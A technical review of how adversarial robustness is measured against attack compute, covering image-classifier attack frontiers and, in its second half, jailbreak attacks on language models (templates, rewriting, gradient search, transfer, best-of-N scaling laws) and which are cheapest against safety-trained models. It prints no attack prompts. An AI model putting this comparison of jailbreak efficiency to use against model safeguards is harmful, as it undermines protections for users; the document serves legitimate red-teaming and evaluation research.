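An evaluator draws a frontier for a classifier by running a pool of attacks on it, recording each attack's success and compute use, and keeping the best results. Since 2022, researchers have done this in several ways, disagreeing about what belongs on the horizontal axis and whether "best" means the best single attack or the best attack for each image. The second choice affects how much compute a point on the frontier requires.

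### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built their pool by splitting known white-box attacks into parts and recombining them. Each attack uses one of four measures of error, one of three ways of weighting the input's features, one of three norms and one of four optimisers. It may also use a random start, a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid, or both. Most of these parts can be combined freely, and together they give 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

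They also added compute to the threat model. Each adversarial example z has a combined cost

B = ‖z − x‖_p + θ·T,

where T is the time the attack took to make it and θ, which they varied from 0 to 2, is the weight on time. The Pareto Ensemble Attack is a hypothetical attack that uses, at each combined cost, whichever of the 576 attacks leaves the lowest accuracy. Its curve is the lower envelope of all the individual curves, and Sheatsley and colleagues rank attacks by the area between their own curve and the envelope. In tests on seven datasets, ranging from photographs to network traffic, no single attack matched the envelope at every cost.

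The size of the attack pool mattered because a frontier made only from published attacks would have made the classifier look more robust than it was. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the best attack under the ℓ0 norm cut accuracy below 1% with a perturbation 41% smaller than the best known attack needed. The perturbation was 50% smaller under ℓ2 and 8% smaller under ℓ∞.

In the same experiment, a fixed target was clearly misleading. FAB and a similar attack, DeepFool, reduced accuracy very steeply at tiny perturbation sizes, but neither got it below 1%. Both therefore counted as failures when judged by the perturbation needed to reach that target, although their curves were among the best.

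On MNIST, giving weight to time changed the ranking of attacks under ℓ0 but hardly affected it under ℓ∞. Changing the classifier could overturn the ranking. The ten best ℓ2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST classifier had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones.

The weight θ has the same drawback as the coefficient α that Mao and colleagues used to merge success and compute. At θ = 0.5, an attack with a perturbation size of 0.2 and a time of 1 has the same B as one with a perturbation size of 0.6 and a time of 0.2. The first changes the image a third as much and the second is five times as fast, but a curve plotted against B does not distinguish them. Readers also cannot use that curve to find the success rate at a given ε and amount of compute.

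### Adversarial hypervolume

In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) draw a front for each image with perturbation size on one axis and the classifier's confidence, measured by its margin, on the other. The margin is the probability the classifier gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class, or zero if that difference is negative. The front shows the smallest margin an attack can achieve at each perturbation size. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under the front, so a larger hypervolume means a more robust classifier. They estimate it by running a standard attack at several fixed perturbation sizes and adding up the areas of the resulting strips.

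The measure can distinguish between weak defences whose robust accuracies are all close to zero, such as compressing each image before classifying it. However, a developer can increase the area without making any image harder to misclassify, by multiplying the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This leaves every label unchanged but generally makes the classifier more confident, which widens the margins. The front also has no compute axis.

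### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues compared attacks rather than defences. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the original developers' code, and allowed each implementation at most 2,000 passes per image. They enforced the limit by wrapping the classifier in a program that counts passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far, because some attacks return their last attempt instead of their best.

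For each image, the frontier uses the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation found. An attack's optimality score measures how close it comes to this frontier, and 100% means that it matched the best known result on every image. On CIFAR-10, the top scores ranged from 92.9% under ℓ2 to 98.4% under ℓ0, so even the best attacks missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

Some of the differences came from software. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% and the version in one library scored about 26%. The library's version started from five random points instead of one and used up its passes before trying smaller perturbations. Its low score therefore partly reflects the limit on passes, and it might have done better with a higher one.

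AttackBench reports passes and runtime alongside optimality but ranks attacks by optimality alone. The table lists the five leading attacks on ImageNet under ℓ1. APGD-T is the version of APGD that targets particular wrong classes. EAD, ALMA and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

| Attack | Passes | Runtime (seconds) | Optimality (%) |
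|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 609 | 77.5 | 90.7 |
| APGD-T | 1,117 | 990.1 | 94.8 |
| APGD | 1,366 | 1,085.9 | 98.0 |
| ALMA | 1,946 | 359.3 | 92.5 |
| PDPGD | 1,998 | 339.2 | 97.3 |

When compute is measured in passes, EAD, APGD-T and APGD form the Pareto front, and APGD dominates PDPGD. When it is measured by runtime, PDPGD takes less than a third as long as APGD and replaces APGD-T on the front. Cinà and colleagues attribute APGD's slowness to its original code and to the extra search they added to find the smallest perturbation. They consider pass counts the fairer measure because runtime depends on the machine.

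### What a combination of attacks costs

No attacker could reach AttackBench's frontier with 2,000 passes per image. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the pool has 33 implementations, so running them all at up to 2,000 passes each can take up to 66,000 passes per image. That is acceptable for a reference for comparing attacks, but not for a point on a compute–success frontier.

A smaller example shows how to count the compute used by a combination of attacks. Suppose two attacks each take 1,000 passes at a fixed perturbation size. Each breaks 50% of the images, including 20% that both break. Together they break 50 + 50 − 20 = 80%.

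| Procedure | Images broken | Average passes per image | Most passes on any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack only | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First attack, then the second on survivors | 80% | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Both attacks on every image | 80% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the second attack runs only on images that survive the first, half the images need it, which adds 500 passes to the average. A frontier that took the best result for each image but counted only 1,000 passes would show 80% success at a compute level where the evaluator had measured only 50%. The Pareto Ensemble Attack avoids this mistake by using one attack at a time, but it would never exceed 50% because it doesn't combine the attacks' successes.

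An attacker who can average 1,250 passes per image could run the second attack on half the images that survive the first and break 65% of the images. If each image is instead capped at 1,000 passes, the attacker could divide them between the two attacks, but the evaluator would have to measure how well the shortened attacks work.

In this example, the combination also lowers the number of passes per success from 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 to 1,500/0.8 = 1,875, because the second attack breaks 60% of the first attack's survivors, while either attack alone breaks 50% of fresh images. If the two attacks had more successes in common, the attacker would do better to move on to new images than to attack the survivors.

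An evaluator can save compute by skipping images that the first attack has already broken, but only when the perturbation size is fixed. Finding the smallest successful perturbation requires running both attacks on every image, because the second might find a smaller one than the first.

### Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method that does count the compute used by the whole combination. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image x. If d_x is the size of the smallest one found, robust accuracy at perturbation size ε, written ρ(ε), is the share of images in the test set D with d_x > ε. One set of distances gives the whole robustness–perturbation curve. For five images with distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0 and 40% at ε = 0.35. Each distance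 is at least as large as the true minimum, so the whole curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

The pool contains seven attack algorithms. One is a new version of APGD that shrinks the permitted region after each success and expands it after each failure, so that a single run approaches the smallest successful perturbation. The evaluator can also rerun an algorithm with any of nine wrong classes as its target, and can run most of the algorithms from five random starting points. Each run stops at 1,000 passes. The attack frontier is the curve computed from each image's smallest distance across all runs in the pool.

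The attack optimality index measures how close an attack, or a combination of attacks, comes to this frontier. The formula is the same as AttackBench's:

AOI(a) = (ρ(0)·ε_min − A_a) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − A*).

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy without any attack, ε_min is the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero, A_a is the area under attack a's curve up to ε_min, and A* is the area under the frontier. The rectangle ρ(0)·ε_min is the area that would remain if no attack succeeded. The index divides the area that attack a removes from this rectangle by the area that the whole pool removes. With ρ(0) = 0.9, ε_min = 1, A* = 0.30 and A_a = 0.36, the index is 0.54/0.60, or 90%.

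The most resistant image in the test set determines ε_min, so a single image can push the index towards 100%. Suppose one image in a thousand resists every attack up to a perturbation size of 2 instead of 1. The areas under the two curves barely change, but the rectangle doubles, and the index rises to 1.44/1.50, or 96%. The difference between scores of 97% and 99% may therefore be more significant than it looks.

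### Dividing a fixed number of passes

There are far too many possible allocations to try them all, so Scionis and colleagues use a greedy procedure to look for a combination close to the frontier.

1. The program starts with no attacks and a total budget of Q passes per image.
2. It considers every way of adding a run or lengthening an existing one, in units of 100 passes.
3. For each, it divides the gain in the average optimality index by the number of extra passes.
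4. It makes the change with the largest gain per pass, and repeats until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

They saved the allocation at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. Each larger version contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-pass version uses 800 passes on the FMN attack, 800 on the new APGD with cross-entropy and 2,400 on the new APGD with the ratio loss, mostly on restarts. Some attacks get very short runs. For example, FMN's main run under ℓ1 has only 100 passes, because further steps rarely improve on what the other attacks find.

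The study covers 30 robust classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each and all four norms. Scionis and colleagues used 17 classifiers to choose the allocations and held out the other 13 to test them. The average index never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups. This is reassuring after the MNIST result, where the best attacks on one classifier did badly on another, but the study didn't include any non-robust classifiers.

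### Comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the fixed package of four attacks that RobustBench uses, tests one perturbation size at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes for each classifier and joined the points with straight lines to get a curve. The table compares AutoAttack with their combinations on the 13 held-out classifiers. The last two columns use only the standard perturbation size for each norm.

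| Norm | Index at least as high, 4,000 passes | Index at least as high, 12,000 passes | Robust accuracy as low or lower, 12,000 passes | Mean robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The advantage is clearest under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the most widely used norm, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the size at which evaluators normally use it. Comparing whole curves is less certain than comparing attacks at one size, because estimating AutoAttack's area with straight lines between ten points can misstate it, and many of the differences in the index under ℓ∞ are only one or two tenths of a point.

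The two methods also differ in how their compute depends on the classifier. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has broken it, so it takes fewer passes on weak classifiers. Under ℓ∞, it averaged 192 passes per image on a held-out classifier with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. These averages are consistent with about 190 passes for each image it breaks and 9,800 for each image it fails to break. AutoAttack therefore takes fewer passes than even the 4,000-pass combination when robust accuracy is below about 40%, and more when it is higher.

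The minimum-norm combinations need much less compute than AutoAttack to produce a whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. If robust accuracy averages 50% over ten sizes, running AutoAttack once at each size takes about 50,000 passes per image in total. A single run of a minimum-norm combination takes 12,000 passes per image and gives the robust accuracy at every size.

However, the pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients. One such defence was the Xiao classifier, against which the black-box Square Attack did best. On a classifier like that, a combination could have an optimality index near 100% and still greatly overstate robustness, because every attack in the pool would share the same weakness.

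### The defence frontier

To rank classifiers, Scionis and colleagues build a second frontier. For each image, they take the classifier that needed the largest perturbation. The resulting curve belongs to an imaginary defence that always uses the best classifier for the image in front of it. The defence optimality index is the area under a classifier's own curve divided by the area under this defence frontier:

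DOI(f) = A(f) / A*_def.

The area under a robustness–perturbation curve is simply the average distance, since

∫ ρ(ε) dε = (1/|D|) · Σ ∫ 1[d_x > ε] dε = (1/|D|) · Σ d_x.

The index compares average smallest perturbations. Suppose classifier F needs perturbations of 2 and 4 on two images, and classifier G needs 3 and 1. The defence frontier uses the larger distance for each image, 3 and 4, which gives a mean of 3.5. The classifiers' own means are 3 and 2, so F scores 3/3.5, or 86%, and G scores 2/3.5, or 57%.

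Every classifier has the same denominator, so adding a new one to the pool can change the existing classifiers' scores but not their order. Hypervolume lacks this advantage when its reference point is taken from the results. The evaluator does not have to choose an ε, but the index gives equal weight to every unit of perturbation size, including sizes much larger than the usual limits.

Comparing two classifiers at one perturbation size can give the opposite ranking from comparing them over the whole curve. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the Wang classifier has 70.3% robust accuracy at the standard size, compared with 58.9% for the Maini classifier. But their curves cross at a larger size, and the Maini classifier has the higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%. The Wang classifier is still the better choice for a user who expects only small perturbations.

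### How often rankings change with perturbation size

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the classifiers by AutoAttack's results at different perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places over the range tested. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

Another result in the same study weakens the case that a single ε is arbitrary. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of classifiers in the study changed order above the standard perturbation size. They were two ImageNet classifiers, by Chen and by Rodríguez-Muñoz, with robust accuracies of 45.3% and 54.1% at the standard size. Most of the reordering under ℓ∞ probably happens at smaller sizes, where a classifier's rank depends more on its accuracy without any attack, which evaluators usually report already. The standard ℓ∞ ranking seems to remain mostly accurate for perturbations larger than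 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet.

Changing the norm has a much larger effect. One of two classifiers by Gowal and colleagues ranks first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. One of two classifiers that Zhong and colleagues trained against ℓ0 attacks ranks first under ℓ0 and 18th of 20 under each of the other norms.

### What the compute axis adds

Tripling the number of passes had a much smaller effect than changing the norm. The table gives the average optimality index on the 13 held-out classifiers and the largest drop in any one classifier's robust accuracy at the standard perturbation size. The study has no standard perturbation size for ℓ0.

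| Norm | Index at 4,000 passes (%) | Index at 12,000 passes (%) | Largest drop in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 97.1 | 99.3 | – |
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 3.2 |
| ℓ2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 1.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.3 | 99.6 | 0.6 |

Ranking the classifiers by the defence optimality index gave the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the only difference was that the Wang and Xu classifiers were almost level at 4,000 passes. Under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, several adjacent classifiers swapped places, but none moved more than two places between 4,000 and 12,000 passes.

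Rankings at one perturbation size were slightly less stable. Under ℓ1 at the standard size, the Chen classifier for CIFAR-10 led the Wang classifier 11.4% to 11.1% at 4,000 passes but trailed it 9.5% to 10.4% at 12,000. These gaps are three and nine images out of 1,000.

The ℓ0 results also show why a benchmark should publish the areas as well as the index. More passes can only lower a classifier's measured robustness, yet the Maini classifier's index rose from 60.8% to 64.6% between 4,000 and 12,000 passes, because the area under the defence frontier shrank by a larger proportion than the area under the Maini classifier's curve. A reader who saw only the index might think the classifier had become harder to attack.

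The clearest benefit of the compute axis here is that evaluators can reject weak candidates early. If a new classifier's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop and save two-thirds of the compute, because further passes can only lower the new curve. Under ℓ∞, the Maini classifier's curve falls below the leading Gowal classifier's in this way at every perturbation size. This comparison shows only which classifier would score lower under the 12,000-pass test, and that may not be the weaker one.

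For these classifiers, the success rate is nearly flat between 4,000 and 12,000 passes, the range where Carlini and colleagues wanted evaluators to measure it. Reporting a single figure from this range therefore loses little information about compute. But the range covers only a factor of three, and its lowest point is already twice AttackBench's limit for a single attack. A figure from this range cannot show how often attacks succeed with 50 or 500 passes.

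### Cheaper attacks and lower budgets

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of AutoAttack's compute is unnecessary. Its white-box attack runs in cycles of 30 steps and allows perturbations larger than ε during the first third of each cycle, which helps it escape from places where small steps no longer increase the error. The attack then pulls the image back, and only examples within ε count as successes. After the first run, it restarts only on images where it had nearly succeeded.

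The attack left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench classifiers under ℓ∞. It used on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. It dominates AutoAttack on those 95 classifiers, so AutoAttack drops off the frontier of attack success against compute. On the other ten, AutoAttack stays on the frontier only where it succeeded more often, not where the two attacks tied. The compute needed to match AutoAttack's success rate fell by more than 90% without any change to the classifiers.

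The saving is valuable to evaluators. Pan and colleagues report that AutoAttack takes about 115 and 177 hours on one GPU to evaluate the top two CIFAR-10 classifiers on the leaderboard. But that is only about 41 and 64 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images, so the saving hardly matters to an attacker who wants to alter one image.

Hou and colleagues tested much smaller budgets. They plotted accuracy under attack against compute on three image datasets, with 20 steps of a standard gradient attack as the full budget. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the full budget is 40 passes, a hundredth of the smallest budget that Scionis and colleagues tested. Hou and colleagues' own attack, which skips layers whose inputs have barely changed, lowered accuracy more than three standard attacks did at every level of compute, and the difference was largest at the smallest budgets.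 A version of the gradient attack with momentum was the best of the other three, but it too became much weaker with fewer steps.

Attacks therefore differ more at low budgets than at high ones. These curves cannot show whether the same is true of defences, because Hou and colleagues used a single network design for all their image tests. If some defences mainly slow an attack while others stop it, their curves should cross somewhere below 4,000 passes. Scionis and colleagues recorded the distance every 10 passes in every run, so they could draw the low end of the curve for all 30 classifiers without running another attack.

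## Risk–compute curves for language models

The image-classifier curves of Scionis and colleagues start at 4,000 passes, when most attacks have nearly finished. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured risk–compute curves for the early part of an attack on language models. Their curves stop after ten steps, each of which sends one query to the model under attack.

### Ten models and three classes of attack

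The study, published in June 2026, covers ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked nine of them directly, using gradient search, templates and rewriting. The template attack picked one of eight wordings at random at each step. The rewriting attack gave the target's last answer to a second model with 7 billion parameters, which reworded the request.

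The requests came from two benchmarks, HarmBench (200 harmful requests in 6 categories) and JailbreakBench (100 in 10 categories). A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged every answer, and each attack stopped at its first success. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

Their main measure is the compute to 50% risk,

C_50(M, π) = min { C̄(M, π, λ) : R(M, π, λ) ≥ 0.5 },

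where R is the success rate of attack π on model M within λ steps and C̄ is the average compute spent per request by then. If the success rate is still below 50% after ten steps, they record infinity. The table gives the results on HarmBench in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
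| Tulu 3, SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
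| Qwen3-4B, safety-trained | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Some of these figures are about a quarter of what the study's own cost formulas give, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute values.

### The units of average efficiency

The second measure is average efficiency, the area under the risk–compute curve divided by the average compute used after all ten steps:

AE(M, π) = (1/C̄_max) · ∫ R dC̄.

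The area under the curve is measured in success rate times TFLOPs, so dividing it by TFLOPs gives a number without units, the average height of the curve. However, the published table lists average efficiency in thousandths of risk per TFLOP, and there is no explanation in the appendices.

The published values fit a simpler formula, the success rate after ten steps divided by the average compute used by then. Under gradient search, the success rate on the DPO model barely passes 50%, so the attack's total compute must be close to 521.2 TFLOPs. Dividing 0.52 by 521.2 gives the published figure of 0.0010 per TFLOP. An average height of 0.001 would be far too low for a curve that ends at 52%.

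This reading is an inference, and the discrepancy is unresolved. If it is right, average efficiency depends only on the end of the curve, and its reciprocal is the compute used per success. The compute per success would be about 19 TFLOPs for templates on the Tulu 3 base model and about 1,000 TFLOPs for gradient search on the DPO model.

### Training stages and model size

Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check.

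Under templates, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rises from 9.2 to 52.4 TFLOPs after SFT, then falls to 40.9 after DPO and 25.7 after RLVR. The finished model takes about half as much compute to break as the SFT version. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contain few adversarial requests and that RLVR's simple rewards give too little weight to well-judged refusals, but they did not test either explanation. Success rates after ten steps (50%, 67% and 90%) put the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions in the same order, so a benchmark without a compute axis would also have shown the decline.

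Measuring compute is more informative when comparing model sizes. Template attacks succeed on 94% to 99% of requests for all three Qwen2.5 models, but reaching 50% success takes 2.8 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. With gradient search, it takes 20 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects strongly against gradient search and weakly against templates.

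Much of that contrast comes from the target's size. By the study's formulas, a gradient-search step on the 7-billion-parameter model uses about 5 times as much compute as one on the smallest model, so the attack needs only about 4 times as many steps. A template attempt uses about 1.1 times as much, so the number of attempts rises about 2.5 times. Counted in steps or attempts, the larger model is harder to break with either attack, and the difference between the attacks is modest. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models are not consistently more robust unless they have had explicit safety training. All three Qwen2.5 models have probably had some.

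The two benchmarks rank the models almost identically. The rank correlation between the benchmarks is at least 0.98 for compute to 50% risk for every attack, and at least 0.96 for success rates. Some requests appear in both benchmarks, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Benchmark averages hide large differences between kinds of request. On the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, template attacks needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, templates even had more success per TFLOP on the safety-trained model than on the original.

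### Transfer from a smaller model

The tenth model, Qwen3-8B, stood in for a closed model whose gradients an attacker cannot compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran gradient search on another model and tried the resulting text on Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose over the first few steps and levelled off at 15% on HarmBench, and it reached 6% on JailbreakBench.

The paper's model description lists the source model for the transfer attack as the 8-billion-parameter DPO version of Tulu 3, but its results, tables and figures list Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. The smaller model fits the compute figures better. If average efficiency is success divided by total compute, the transfer attack used about 31 TFLOPs over all ten steps, whereas gradient search needed at least 59.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% success on any 8-billion-parameter model in the study.

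Ehghaghi and colleagues go too far in concluding from the levelling-off that extra compute would not help. Their gradient search ran for only ten steps on a small source model, whereas a full search usually runs for 500. Their result shows how little a brief search transfers, and a longer search or a different source model might do better.

### From three curves to one frontier

The version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning to resist harmful requests was less robust to gradient search than the original model at every level of compute. After ten steps, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against the safety-trained model and 36% against the original. Under rewriting, the two curves cross, with the original model more robust at the lowest levels of compute and the safety-trained model more robust at higher levels. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the worse result under gradient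 search to safety training on natural-language requests, which the odd strings produced by gradient search do not resemble.

Templates reach 50% attack success with the least compute for all nine models. They need 21.2 TFLOPs for the original Qwen3-4B and 24.5 for the safety-trained version, so safety training this model makes little difference to an attacker who can choose between attacks. The cost–success frontier keeps only the best attack at each level of compute. The next table shows this frontier, based on the published figures, with total compute estimated as success divided by average efficiency.

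| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Safety-trained Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, to 50% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Templates, all ten steps | 86% at about 39 | 83% at about 52 |
| Rewriting, all ten steps | 98% at about 59 | 75% at about 99 (dominated) |
| Gradient search, all ten steps | 36% at about 400 (dominated) | 67% at about 320 (dominated) |

Safety training raises the compute needed to reach a 50% attack success rate by only 16%. It has a larger effect at the top of the frontier, where the best attack on the original model succeeds on 98% of requests and no attack on the safety-trained model exceeds 83%. The frontier therefore shows a modest improvement in robustness, although the gradient-search curves alone would suggest that safety training made the model easier to attack.

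By the same reasoning, gradient search is not on any of the nine frontiers, at least at the points in the published table. It never succeeds more often than templates after ten steps, and it always uses more compute. The twentyfold increase with model size is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's lowest-compute option, which rises only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs.

Ranking the nine models by the least compute any attack needs to reach 50% success gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the highest success rate of any attack after ten steps. The SFT and DPO versions of Tulu 3 are the two safest in both rankings. Measuring compute is most useful for distinguishing the five models on which some attack succeeds at least 97% of the time, because the minimum compute needed to reach 50% varies among them by a factor of almost three.

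These frontiers come from three attacks run separately. An attacker could try templates first and then use rewriting on the requests where templates fail. This might work better than either attack alone, but the study did not test combinations. If a developer blocks all eight templates, rewriting becomes the tested attack that reaches 50% success with the least compute, at 31.3 TFLOPs for the original Qwen3-4B and 44.8 for the safety-trained version.

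### Why ten steps are too few

Three entries in the main table are for attacks that did not reach 50%. For gradient search, the run stopped after 2% of its usual length. On the same estimate of total compute, reaching 50% would take more than about 400 TFLOPs for Qwen3-4B and more than about 120 TFLOPs for rewriting on the SFT model. Recording both as infinity hides this difference.

The threshold can also turn a tiny difference in success rate into an infinite difference in compute. Templates averaged a 50% success rate on the SFT model, with a margin of two percentage points, and the table gives a finite compute figure of 52.4 TFLOPs. Some of the ten seeds probably ended just below 50%, and the paper does not say how the seeds were averaged.

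He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, ran 11 attacks for up to 100 queries per request and found that their ranking changed with the number of queries. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an attack that searches a tree of rewritten requests had a success rate of 60.5% after five queries, compared with 43.5% for a simpler attack that sends randomly altered copies of the request and uses no attacker model. After 100 queries, the simpler attack had the higher success rate, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%.

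He and colleagues also object to putting everything on a FLOP axis. Only the company that runs a closed model knows how many FLOPs a query takes, and two attacks that use equal FLOPs may carry very different risks of detection for the attacker. He and colleagues instead plot success against queries and count calls to the attacker model separately.

When compute is measured in both queries to the target model and calls to the attacker model, each success rate has its own Pareto front. One rewriting attack averaged a 98.7% success rate over five models with only 3.9 queries per request, but it called its attacker model many times between queries. Other attacks used more queries and fewer attacker-model calls. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, six attacks that use an attacker model reached a 60% success rate but only three reached 90%, and the Pareto fronts at those two rates differed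 considerably.

Their results also limit what we can infer about newer models from the June 2026 frontiers. One set of eight templates averaged a 90.7% success rate on the five older models. On three newer commercial models, with a stricter judge, the same set succeeded on 33% of requests for GPT-5 and 11% each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tree-search attack succeeded on 50%, 12% and 43%, respectively, within 20 queries. On such models, templates may no longer be the attack that needs the least compute to reach a given success rate, and on some of them templates may not reach that rate at all.

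The attacker model also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter model for all their rewriting. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models and treats success as depending on the capability gap between them. A stronger attacker model would use more compute per step but might need fewer steps.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

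If the first hundred attempts predicted the next ten thousand, short runs would be less of a problem. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the attack with randomly altered requests, fitted a power law to the success rate after N attempts:

−log ASR(N) = a·N^(−b).

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve that share. The researchers used the fit to forecast success from a tenth of the samples, although the GPT-4o data already curved slightly away from the line, towards more success than the law predicts.

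*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) asks whether anyone should expect a power law here. On a single request with a constant success probability p per attempt, the chance of surviving N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and so much faster than a power law. The slower decline comes from averaging over requests of different difficulty:

1 − ASR(N) = E[(1 − p)^N].

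Attacks succeed early on the easy requests. After N attempts, most of the remaining requests have a per-attempt success probability p below about 1/N, so the shape of the curve depends on how many very resistant requests the benchmark contains.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. For large N this gives

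1 − ASR(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, and α and β are the two parameters of the distribution. A small α means many very resistant requests and slow growth. To forecast, they start from the success rate measured after n attempts:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α.

If 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts about 8% after 1,000. Feng and colleagues report a mean error for such forecasts of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack with random alterations was behind after one attempt but ahead after 15.

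### Where the fitted curves fail

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a different shape when they first added adversarial text to the request and then sampled repeatedly. For k samples, they fit

1 − ASR(k) ≈ C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk).

The exponential factor appears when even the most resistant request has some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer, and μ increases with that minimum. Without adversarial text, μ was zero and the power law held. Adding adversarial text made the unbroken share fall much faster on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but a stronger OpenAI model still followed the power law.

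Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the evidence for an exponential phase. He assumes that −log p, a measure of how resistant a request is, has roughly a normal distribution across requests, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The exponent then keeps growing with the number of attempts:

exponent at N ≈ (log N − m)/σ² for large N.

To test this, he attacked two Qwen2.5 models with random alterations of 400 requests. He fitted curves to the first 100 alterations of each request and compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Across three ways of labelling answers as harmful, his forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 for the Beta formula and 1.4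 to 20 for a plain power law.

Biroli attributes the exponential phase to the size of the benchmark. With 400 requests, the average is a sum of 400 exponentials. Once the others have nearly vanished, only the hardest request remains, and the unbroken share becomes

(1 − p_min)^N / 400,

which is exponential whatever the model is like. In subsets of his data, the exponential phase began later when the subset contained more requests, as this explanation predicts. It does not rule out a real minimum for heavily attacked models such as those of Halder and colleagues, but a few hundred requests cannot distinguish a real minimum from the hardest item in the sample.

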